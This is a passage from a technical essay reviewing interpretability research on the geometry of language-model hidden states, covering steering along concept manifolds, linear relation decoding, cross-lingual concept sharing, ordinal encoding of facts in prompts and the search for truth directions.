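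Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) developed this idea in a theory of how such manifolds arise. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Modell and colleagues found that the angle between two hidden states tracks their difference in meaning when the states are close together. For distant states, the angle preserves only the rank order of those differences. They also found that successive years trace a curve through several dimensions, though a year is only one number, and suggested that the bending lets later layers read more properties linearly. For example, if years lay on a straight line, no linear readout could be high for the 1950s and low for both 1900 and 2000. A linear readout could do this if the curve also bent into a second dimension, as a parabola does.

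### Following the curve

If a model uses these curves, then steering along one should work better than steering in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28. They asked questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. Then they

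1. averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on;
2. drew a smooth curve through those points;
3. drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the same answers;
4. replaced the model's hidden state with 50 successive points on the way from one answer to another, either along the first curve or along a straight line.

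Along the curve, the probability moved smoothly from day to day in the right order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words got more probability than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the deviation was on average 2.8 times smaller along the curve.

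This result is less surprising than it looks, because the curve was built to pass through the average state for Wednesday. A path along it from Tuesday to Friday therefore has to visit a state that normally produces "Wednesday". Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, and that result is harder to explain away. They started with a path through normal outputs and used an optimizer to search for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states it found followed the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47 for the curve, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

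Distances showed much the same pattern. When the concepts were ages, distance along the curve of hidden states correlated at 0.999 with distance along the curve of outputs, while straight-line distance correlated at only 0.36. For weekdays, the two correlations were close, at 0.99 and 0.89.

In all four tasks, the concepts have a known order and are themselves the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that refusal or sycophancy may not have such a tidy shape. They also had to know the order of the days in advance to draw the curve. Someone extracting a truth space would often not know what shape to look for.

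The shape can also depend on the question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models three sentences about people and dates and then asked for one of the people. A circle fitted the dates best when the question asked who came first, and clusters fitted best when it asked who did something in spring. The question comes after the dates, so any regrouping in response to it has to happen at later tokens.

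Tiblias and colleagues did most of this work on open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and found similar shapes in Llama models with up to 70 billion. The models seem to use this geometry, because adding noise to the part of the state that contained the shape made their answers worse, while the same noise in random parts had almost no effect. But there may be no single map of dates to extract, because the layers may rearrange the starting arrangement for each question.

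### Relations as linear maps

The relation between "king" and "queen" could be one fixed vector that one adds. "Capital of" probably can't work like that, because there is no reason why the step from France to Paris should be parallel to the step from Japan to Tokyo. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues tried something more flexible in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024). For each relation they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

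o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the hidden state for the subject, here France, and o is the state from which the model predicts the object, Paris.

A matrix fitted to a list of capitals could simply memorize them, as a linear probe can. Hernandez and colleagues therefore took W from the model's own computation. Call that computation F, so that o = F(s). Near one particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

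where J is the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. This has the required form, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged W and b over a few subjects and scaled W by a tuned factor.

If the linear map gives the right capital for new countries, the state for France must already contain information about Paris, because W and b are the same for every country. Hernandez and colleagues found that the map worked for some relations, but for many others the model gave the right answers and the map did not. In those cases the model has the relation in some other usable form.

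A failure could also come from the method, since derivatives at a few subjects are a crude summary of many layers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe instead. The probe receives only the model's hidden state for a sentence, such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", and predicts the probabilities the model would give to "past", "present" and "future" if asked for the tense. The paper does the same for the sentence's language, its truth, and whether it expresses an opinion.

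The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the probe's top answer matched the model's with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. At the middle layers, the probe scored about 0.9 or higher on tense and truth in both models. On language, it scored 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. The method of Hernandez and colleagues came close to the probe's scores only on truth, so it had missed some linear structure.

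The probe's scores for opinions are easy to misread. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, so a constant could match them without using the hidden state. Llama's answers about opinions were worse than always guessing the most common label, yet the probe matched them with a score of 0.88, because a linear probe that predicts a model's answers also predicts its mistakes.

The larger limitation is that these are properties of sentences, each with at most 20 possible answers. "Capital of" relates two things and has about 200 answers, and "wrote" has many more. Valer and colleagues strengthen the case that models encode properties linearly, but the mixed results of Hernandez and colleagues remain the better guide to relations between things.

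### Water words and temperatures

Relations might also appear in how whole groups of concepts are arranged. For example, boiling water goes with 100 °C and icy water with about 1 °C. Cowley and colleagues asked whether Gemma-2-2B's states for water words form the same pattern as its states for temperatures. Their method has five steps.

1. *Make a vector for each concept.* For "snow", they computed a steering vector from 72 everyday requests, each with one reply that mentions snow and one that mentions no water at all. They did this for 18 water words and for every whole temperature from −20 to 110 °C. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words.
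2. *Take differences.* They call the difference between two vectors in the same group a move. The move from icy water to boiling water has a counterpart in the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They used 49 such moves, all from colder to warmer.
3. *Compare moves within each group.* For each of the 1,176 pairs of water moves, they measured the angle between the two moves. Then they did the same for the temperature moves.
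4. *Compare the two lists.* They ranked each list and computed the correlation between the ranks. At layer 10 it was 0.62.
5. *Shuffle.* They reassigned the temperatures to the water words at random and repeated the comparison. The correlation averaged 0.31, and 95% of shuffles stayed at or below 0.41.

The shuffled average isn't zero because two moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar regardless of their labels, so the result is the gap between 0.62 and 0.31. No more than one in 5,000 shuffles scored as high as the real pairing.

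However, the moves from one group are almost perpendicular to their counterparts in the other, with a mean cosine of 0.07, so the two groups don't share a "warmer" direction. A small example with four-number vectors shows how this is compatible with the previous result.

| Move | Water words | Temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| icy to cold / 1 °C to 8 °C | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| cold to boiling / 8 °C to 100 °C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
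| icy to boiling / 1 °C to 100 °C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each water move is perpendicular to its temperature counterpart, so the cosine is 0. The angles between the water moves are 90, 45 and 45 degrees, and the angles between the temperature moves are the same, so the rank correlation is 1. The two groups have the same shape in different parts of the space. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism in 1970.

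In the example, adding the temperature move (0, 0, 1, 1) to the vector for icy water would give a point outside the plane of the water words, not the vector for boiling water. A truth space would need a separate map from one group to the other, since a list of directions would not include the connection.

Cowley and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. They also tested metaphors such as "argument is war", which pairs "attack" with "criticise" and "retreat" with "back down". That metaphor and "importance is size" beat the shuffles at all four layers tested in all three models, but "ideas are food" was less reliable. Analogies between five professions, which match roles such as doctor with lawyer or clinic with law firm, mostly failed. In Gemma, only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions beat their shuffles. Cowley and colleagues suspect the professions are too similar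 for the method to isolate the analogy.

Shuffling can't detect one weakness in the temperature result. Both groups run from low to high, and shuffling destroys that order. Two unrelated scales, such as water words and ages, might also outperform the shuffled versions if the model arranges them along similar curves. The study would be stronger with such a comparison. Repeating the test in Fahrenheit gave 0.62 again, but this doesn't help because the order and relative spacing are the same. The metaphors are better evidence here because war and argument have no obvious scale.

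The temperature vectors were also poor at steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Celsius vectors averaged 0.19 to 0.50 depending on the layer, while the water words scored between 1.09 and 1.70. Cowley and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the shared arrangement. They compared vectors but didn't change the arrangement to see whether answers about boiling water also changed.

### Geometry from text statistics

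The main objection is that one can derive much of the geometry from how often words appear near each other, so it may be a map of how people use words rather than of the world.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word2vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one vector. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. Word2vec's vectors come, to a good approximation, from the matrix

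Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. The method finds the eigenvectors of M, which are the vectors that M only stretches, and uses those with the largest stretch factors as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its factor.

The four seasons are enough to show how a circle comes out. Suppose M depends only on how far apart two seasons are, with a for the same season, b for neighbours and c for opposites, and a > b > c. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn:

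| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | a | b | c | b |
| Spring | b | a | b | c |
| Summer | c | b | a | b |
| Autumn | b | c | b | a |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) returns that vector multiplied by a − c. With these two vectors as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle, even though the calculation uses no information about weather or the Earth's orbit. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) only shifts all four seasons together, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has the smaller factor a − 2b + c.

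For the twelve months, the same argument gives sines and cosines. For years, which don't wrap around, it gives an open curve with ripples. For US states, it gives something like a map, if nearby states co-occur more often than distant ones. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) do the same for hierarchies. They assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, which holds on average in their data. The first eigenvectors then separate plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. So the hierarchy that Park and colleagues describe need not come from a special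 mechanism for categories.

The result of Cowley and colleagues may have a similar source, though nobody has derived it this way. The agreement between water words and temperatures was already 0.56 at layer 0, the earliest layer they tested, where the model had done very little computation.

The objection is right about where the geometry comes from, but the geometry can still reflect facts about the world. Growth fully explains the width of a tree's rings, yet the rings still record wet and dry years. Similarly, "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August" because people in much of the world ski in winter.

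An experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this reply. They deleted every co-occurrence of two month names from the Wikipedia statistics and computed the vectors again. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carried the information. A handful of these words was enough to produce the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

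Their explanation begins with the time of year, t. Each word i has a season tᵢ when people use it most, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero. Averaging over the year, how often two words occur together depends only on the gap between their seasons, which is exactly the symmetry that produces a circle. In this model, the statistics have their shape because something outside the text influences what people write.

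But the text only describes the world as its writers see it. People in Australia ski in July, yet a model trained mostly on northern texts would still place "ski" near December. A large enough body of fiction about an invented country should also give a model a map of that country by the same mathematics, and the geometry alone wouldn't show which maps are of real places.

To tell whether hidden states reflect facts about the world or patterns of word usage, researchers need cases where the two differ. They could train a small model on texts that state the coordinates of invented towns, and choose which towns appear together without regard to distance. If the hidden states then arranged the towns by location, the model must have learned the map from the stated coordinates, whereas an arrangement based on how often towns appear together would reflect usage.

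Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a long list of words produced by a random walk on it. The hidden states formed the same grid, and distances along that surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the outputs. Training statistics can't explain this, because the words had no such arrangement before the prompt. However, a random walk puts neighbouring squares next to each other in the prompt, so the model could have built the grid from co-occurrence there. A better test would describe the grid in sentences such as "the apple is two squares north of the lamp", in an order that keeps neighbours apart in the text.

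## Whether the encoding stays the same across wordings and languages

The experiments on months, water words and capitals mostly used English prompts. A model could have one circle of months for English and another for French, in which case premise 2 would fail even though premise 1 held. Translations test this well because they change nearly every token but keep most of the content.

### English words in the middle layers

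*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens inside Llama-2 as it translates French into Chinese. English made up 89.7% of the model's training data, and Chinese 0.13%. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" (flower) and left its translation blank. The correct answer was the single token 花.

They read the states in between with the logit lens, which takes a state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix right away, as if it were the final state. This gives a probability for every word at every layer. In the version with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, they found three phases:

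- In layers 1 to 40, the probabilities were close to uniform.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word ("flower") was more likely than the Chinese one.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The 7B and 13B versions went through similar phases, as did all three sizes when filling in a missing word in a Chinese text.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this explanation to one in which the model translates the French into English, processes it in English, and then translates the result into Chinese.

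The logit lens can give an English word for a state that encodes no language. Suppose the first number in a state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the language, with positive values for Chinese. Suppose also that the unembedding vectors are (1, −0.2) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for 花. The state (1, 0) encodes the concept but no language, yet it scores 1 for "flower" and 0.6 for 花, so the logit lens gives the English word. If a later layer adds (0, 1), the scores become 0.8 and 1.4, and the model writes the Chinese word.

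Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of a state lies in directions that affect the choice of the next word. On a scale where the vector of an average output word scores 100%, the states scored about 20% until layer 70 and 30% at the end. The logit lens therefore can't detect much of each state, and that part could hold concepts that aren't tied to any language.

On the four grades of separation, this shows that the concept is decodable before its Chinese wording appears. It doesn't show that the encoding is invariant, because French "fleur" and German "Blume" could still lead to different states that both favour "flower".

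### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested invariance by patching. They ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on one prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a German word, such as the word for "book", and on another that asked for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as the word for "lemon". Then they copied the state at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the same layer of the French–Chinese prompt. Over 200 such pairs, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

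| Layer of the copied state | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The last token's state apparently encodes the output language a few layers before it encodes the concept. At the layers in between, copying this state from one prompt into another changes the output language but not the concept.

To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the word "lemon" with those at "book", from some starting layer to the end of the model. With any starting layer up to 15, the model output the Chinese word for "book".

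This would also happen if the model had a separate mechanism for every pair of languages, including one that turns German words into Chinese ones. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the states for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and copied the average. A mechanism specialised for German words should work less well on this mixture, but the probability of the right answer rose. It also rose in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

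One of the five averaged languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the Chinese word. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues copied averaged states into a prompt for a definition, and the model defined the right concept about as well as when they gave it the word. This experiment is less open to the objection because, for definitions in English, none of the averaged states came from English words. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the encoding of a noun seems to carry over between tasks as well as languages.

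The improvement from averaging tells us something about additivity too. Write the state for concept C in language ℓ as

h = z_C + z_ℓ + e_Cℓ

where e_Cℓ is the interaction between them. Averaging over languages keeps z_C and blends the language vectors. If the interactions were all zero, the concept part would be exactly as good before averaging as after it, and there would be little reason for the answers to improve. If the interactions point in different directions, they partly cancel. For example, French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado, while German *Anwalt* can only mean a lawyer, so an average of the two should favour the lawyer. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. When they averaged over different prompts in the same two languages, the answers did not improve, which suggests that what cancels is specific to each language.

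So for simple nouns, the later layers can use a shared concept regardless of which language it came from, which meets the "used alone" grade. However, the states are probably not exactly additive. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts and no words like *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods. Nouns also differ from facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", which need a relation.

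In 2025, Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Its researchers split the model's activations into features, components that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The shared features amount to an invariant readout, at least for the word "small" and the relation of opposites.

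The shared part also grew with model size. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If that trend continues, experiments on models with 7 billion parameters underestimate how much the strongest models of 2026 share between languages. But the trend comes from comparing older models, so it can't be used to estimate a value for current ones.

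### From words to sentences

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that models place the representations of inputs with similar meanings close together, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

One study compared 5,260 English sentences with their professional Chinese translations in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that weren't translations of each other. The difference was positive, and largest in the middle layers.

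That is an easy test, since states that encoded only the topic would pass it. A harder one would compare the Chinese translations of "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France".

Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that records who sold, who received and what changed hands. They used both the correct notation and a version with the two names swapped, which contains the same words but makes Evelyn the seller. In the Llama models, the sentences were closer on average to the correct version, so the similarity depends on who did what as well as on vocabulary. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, did little better than chance.

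Their results also support the idea that the English in the middle layers reflects the training data. Llama-3's middle layers favoured English words when it processed Chinese Wikipedia text, but those of Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, favoured Chinese words when it processed English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear preference, yet its states for translations were still similar, so a shared space apparently doesn't have to favour any one language.

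Similar states might have no effect on what a model does, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the states to steer its output. They subtracted Llama-3's state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference to the model's states while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. Steering with the English words changed the tone of the text about as well as steering with Spanish or Chinese ones. The later layers must therefore respond to much the same direction in all three languages, at least for a distinction as coarse as positive versus negative.

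In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had the model complete "4=1+" while they added a vector made by subtracting the English word "three" from "two". At the best strength, the model wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of cases, which keeps the equation correct. They infer that the vector changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "2", it can work out the missing 1 from the text "4=1+2". The experiment therefore shows little more than that English number words can steer which digits the model writes.

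### Facts a model knows in only one language

If facts had a single, language-free encoding, a model that could state a fact in one language should be able to state it in every language it handles well. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that mostly appear in one language. It selected topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages, posed questions about them in that language, and translated the questions into the others. Strong models often failed on the translations, even when they could answer the original.

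Goldman and colleagues distinguish this transfer of knowledge from the transfer of skills. A model can learn to summarise from English examples and apply that skill to Hebrew texts, yet be unable to say in English what it learned from a Hebrew article.

Suppose a model learned about a local politician from Hebrew texts, and someone asks about her in English. The model could fail at three points:

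1. It might not connect the English spelling of her name with the Hebrew one.
2. It might recognise her but retrieve the fact only when the question is in Hebrew.
3. It might retrieve the fact and be unable to express it in English.

Of these failures, a failure to retrieve the fact would count most against premise 2, because it would mean that the stored fact is tied to a particular language. If the model failed to recognise the name or to express the answer, the languages could still share one store that the model has trouble accessing from some of them.

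An open-book test, in which the researcher puts the Hebrew article in the prompt and asks the question in English, can help to tell these apart. If the model now answers correctly, it can match the names and word the answer, so the likely problem is retrieval from the weights. However, a model might match two spellings in the prompt that it wouldn't connect from memory. Patching would be more decisive. If copying the state at the politician's name from a Hebrew run into an English run produced the right answer in English, the fact would be available in any language once the model recognised her.

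Some evidence suggests that models also share parts of fact retrieval across languages. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found large parts of the recall process in multilingual models to be independent of language. The parts that do depend on language may still be enough to explain the failures. Someone who built a truth space by asking a model questions in English would miss whatever the model can retrieve only in Hebrew.

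### The part that drives behaviour

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied both the language and the question format of prompts, in models as large as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. Each prompt gave a few examples of one relation, such as "hot → cold", and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

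They compared two ways of extracting a vector for a relation such as "opposite". Both start from the model's attention heads.

- A *function vector* adds up the outputs of the heads that matter most for the answer. To find them, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer had anything in common, then restored one head's normal output at a time. The heads that raised the probability of the right answer most went into the vector.
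- A *concept vector* adds up the outputs of the heads that are most consistent across formats. Here, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar for two prompts with the same relation, whatever the format, and dissimilar for prompts with different relations.

If models computed with a concept of "opposite" that didn't depend on format, the two methods should find many of the same heads. But the two sets of top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and neither did the two sets of top 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. For one relation, the function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

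The concept vectors are consistent partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for consistency. Steering is a fairer test. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym examples with French translation examples and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model tended towards the French word *salé*. They then added a vector for "opposite", taken from one of the three formats, and recorded which word gained the most probability.

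| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | start of *sucré*, "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start writing an answer option, and the one from French prompts made it produce opposites in French. The concept vector gave the English opposite every time, as one would expect if it contained the relation and little else. But across all relations, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched.

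So a fairly invariant encoding of relations exists, and the later layers respond to it when someone adds it. But when the model works out a relation from examples, it relies mainly on components that mix the relation with the format, so the encoding falls short of the "used alone" grade. Someone extracting a truth space would also have to choose between vectors that work best in one format but also encode that format, and weaker vectors that transfer better to other formats.

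These prompts contained examples to imitate. The relation in "What is the capital of France?" comes from the words of the question, and the model may handle it with other components.

### Facts by order of mention

A prompt can also contain the facts themselves, as when someone pastes in a document and asks about it. Suppose the prompt is "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?" The model could locate the answer by Bob's name or by its position as the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the model's state after the question mostly encodes the position.

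Zhou recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and switched the question from Alice to Bob. Averaged over many lists with different names and foods, the change in the state is what he calls the *ordinal vector*. He models the state as

h = c + a_p + ε

where c depends on the whole list, a_p is an "address" for the fact in position p, and ε is whatever is left over. When only the question changes, c cancels:

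h(second fact) − h(first fact) ≈ a₂ − a₁

If this is right, using new names should not affect the change, and reversing the two sentences should flip its sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change for new names had an average cosine of 0.93 with the ordinal vector, and the cosine was −0.93 when the sentences were reversed. If the state had encoded Bob's name, reversing the sentences would have made little difference.

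In a plain list, the second name belongs to the second fact, so the name's position matches the fact's position. Zhou separated the two positions with lists of four facts in which one fact has two subjects. If a list begins "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the two positions differed, the state was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

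Next, he tested whether the models use this position. He took ordinal vectors from one set of lists and added them to questions about new lists of four facts. For example, one list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth.", and the question is about Petra. Adding the vector that runs from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth". He ran 12,288 such cases on each model.

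| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector gives the intended answer | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Same test with facts in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| Replacing the state with the list's own state for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The ordinal vector also does more than move the model away from its first answer. In the lists with two subjects in one fact, Zhou tried vectors chosen by the order of names, and they produced the answer expected from that order in 0.0% of cases in every model.

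The evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama or Gemma. Replacing one state in Llama produced the intended answer 91.9% of the time, which shows that the state matters, but the shared vector did so only 36.2% of the time. Order of mention explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma. Something else must account for the rest, and Zhou notes that in long lists models also retrieve a fact by the words in it.

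### Whether order is part of the wording

Swapping the two sentences in "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." doesn't change the circumstances in which the text is true. If texts that are true in the same circumstances have the same content, then sentence order is a matter of form. The model's state after "What does Bob eat?" is then far from invariant to form, because the relevant direction flips when the sentences are swapped.

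The encoding of a fact's position in a list depends little on the fact's wording. A vector taken from lists about eating worked nearly as well for lists about owning animals or visiting cities, once Zhou adjusted its length. Adding filler text to the list didn't disrupt it much either, so it tracks position by facts rather than tokens. Since the encoding depends so little on the content of the facts, it probably doesn't depend much on their language either.

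The shelf number is the better comparison, but it doesn't support the hypothesis. Zhou also copied whole states from one list to another. When the copied state came from a question about the first list's second fact, Qwen answered with the second fact of the new list in 80.9% of cases. Saving that state to keep "Bob eats the pear" would therefore preserve little more than the fact's position in the list.

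The copied state does contain the answer's content in later layers. In one example, Gemma was asked what someone in the new list ate, and the right answer was "apple crumble". Zhou copied in a late-layer state from a question about the other list, whose answer was "baked trout". Gemma then answered "baked apple crumble", so by that layer the state carried the first word of the other list's answer.

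Order can also be part of the content. "She took the medicine and felt sick" suggests a different story from "She felt sick and took the medicine". A store that discarded all order as wording would lose that difference.

The result is a reason for caution with prompts that contain documents, where a probe that seems to identify Bob's fact may have learned to identify the second fact. It doesn't apply directly to parametric knowledge, because a question like "What is the capital of France?" comes with no list and so has no order of mention to encode. When Zhou computed the vector from the questions without the facts, it never produced the intended answer.

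### Whether language is only an expression layer

According to the hypothesis, words matter only for input and output. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which finds a role for words in the middle as well. Its method, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats a state from a middle layer as if it were a final one, although the layers may use different coordinates. The Jacobian lens converts the state first:

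lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is a rescaling step, and J is a matrix of derivatives. J measures how a small change in the state affects the model's final states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counted to five, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

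The lens assigns every word in the vocabulary a vector at each layer. "J-space" is the study's name for the set of states that can be built by adding a few of these vectors with positive weights. When the researchers suppressed the J-space part of the model's states, the model could still speak fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The part of a state that the model can readily put into words therefore also seems to support some of the reasoning it does without writing it out.

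A training experiment supports this. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, though they hadn't trained that behaviour. Words like "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space, and removing them mostly undid the improvement.

This fits poorly with Drexler's description of the middle of a model as wordless. However, the method can only find content that has a word. Each of its vectors belongs to a single token, so it has none for "capital of France", although the study describes extensions to longer phrases. The averaging also hides some content. If a component of the state makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even if the model uses it all the time.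 The study reports that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space.

As the example with "flower" and 花 showed, a vector that makes a model likely to say "flower" isn't necessarily specific to English. It could represent a concept that the model would express as "fleur" in a French conversation. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same puzzle in English, French and Chinese and swapping Jacobian lens vectors as it reasons. If a step involves a flower, for example, they could replace the "flower" vector with the English, French or Chinese vector for "tree". If all three change the reasoning in the same way, whatever the language of the puzzle, the words are labels for a shared concept. If only the vector from the puzzle's own language works, language is part of the reasoning, and a truth space would have to include it.

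## Whether hidden states mark true statements as true

A model can share its concepts across languages without its hidden states marking "Rome is the capital of France" as false, since that sentence uses the same kinds of concepts as "Paris is the capital of France". The third premise is that something in the hidden states distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers have mostly looked for a truth direction, along which the states for true and false statements separate.

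### Five properties that usually go together

A direction can separate the true and false statements in a dataset and still track something other than truth. There are at least five candidates:

- *Truth:* things are as the statement describes them.
- *Belief:* the model's internal states represent the statement as true. (What it takes to call such a state a belief is a separate question.)
- *Common opinion:* most people would say it.
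- *Plausibility:* the model gives the text a high probability.
- *Correctness:* the model gave the statement as an answer, and the answer is right.

| | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | "People use only 10% of their brains" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | yes | no | no |
| Would a well-informed model represent it as true? | yes | no | no |
| Do people commonly say it? | yes | no | yes |
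| Is it plausible text? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it a correct answer? | yes, to "Where is Paris?" | no, to "Where is Paris?" | yes, to "What is a popular myth about the brain?" |

The second sentence counts as plausible because Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B, given "The city of Paris is not in", assigns "France" a higher probability of coming next than any other country. The third sentence separates truth from common opinion. If a badly informed model represented it as true, the model's belief would also differ from the truth. For "Paris is in France", all five properties agree, so an experiment that uses only such sentences can't show which of them a direction tracks.

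### A direction that transfers between topics

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements on a few topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which hidden states to study. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Three groups of states affected the answer. The first was at the city's name, the second at the statement's last word and full stop, and the third at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. They studied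 the second group because it comes after the whole statement but before the answer.

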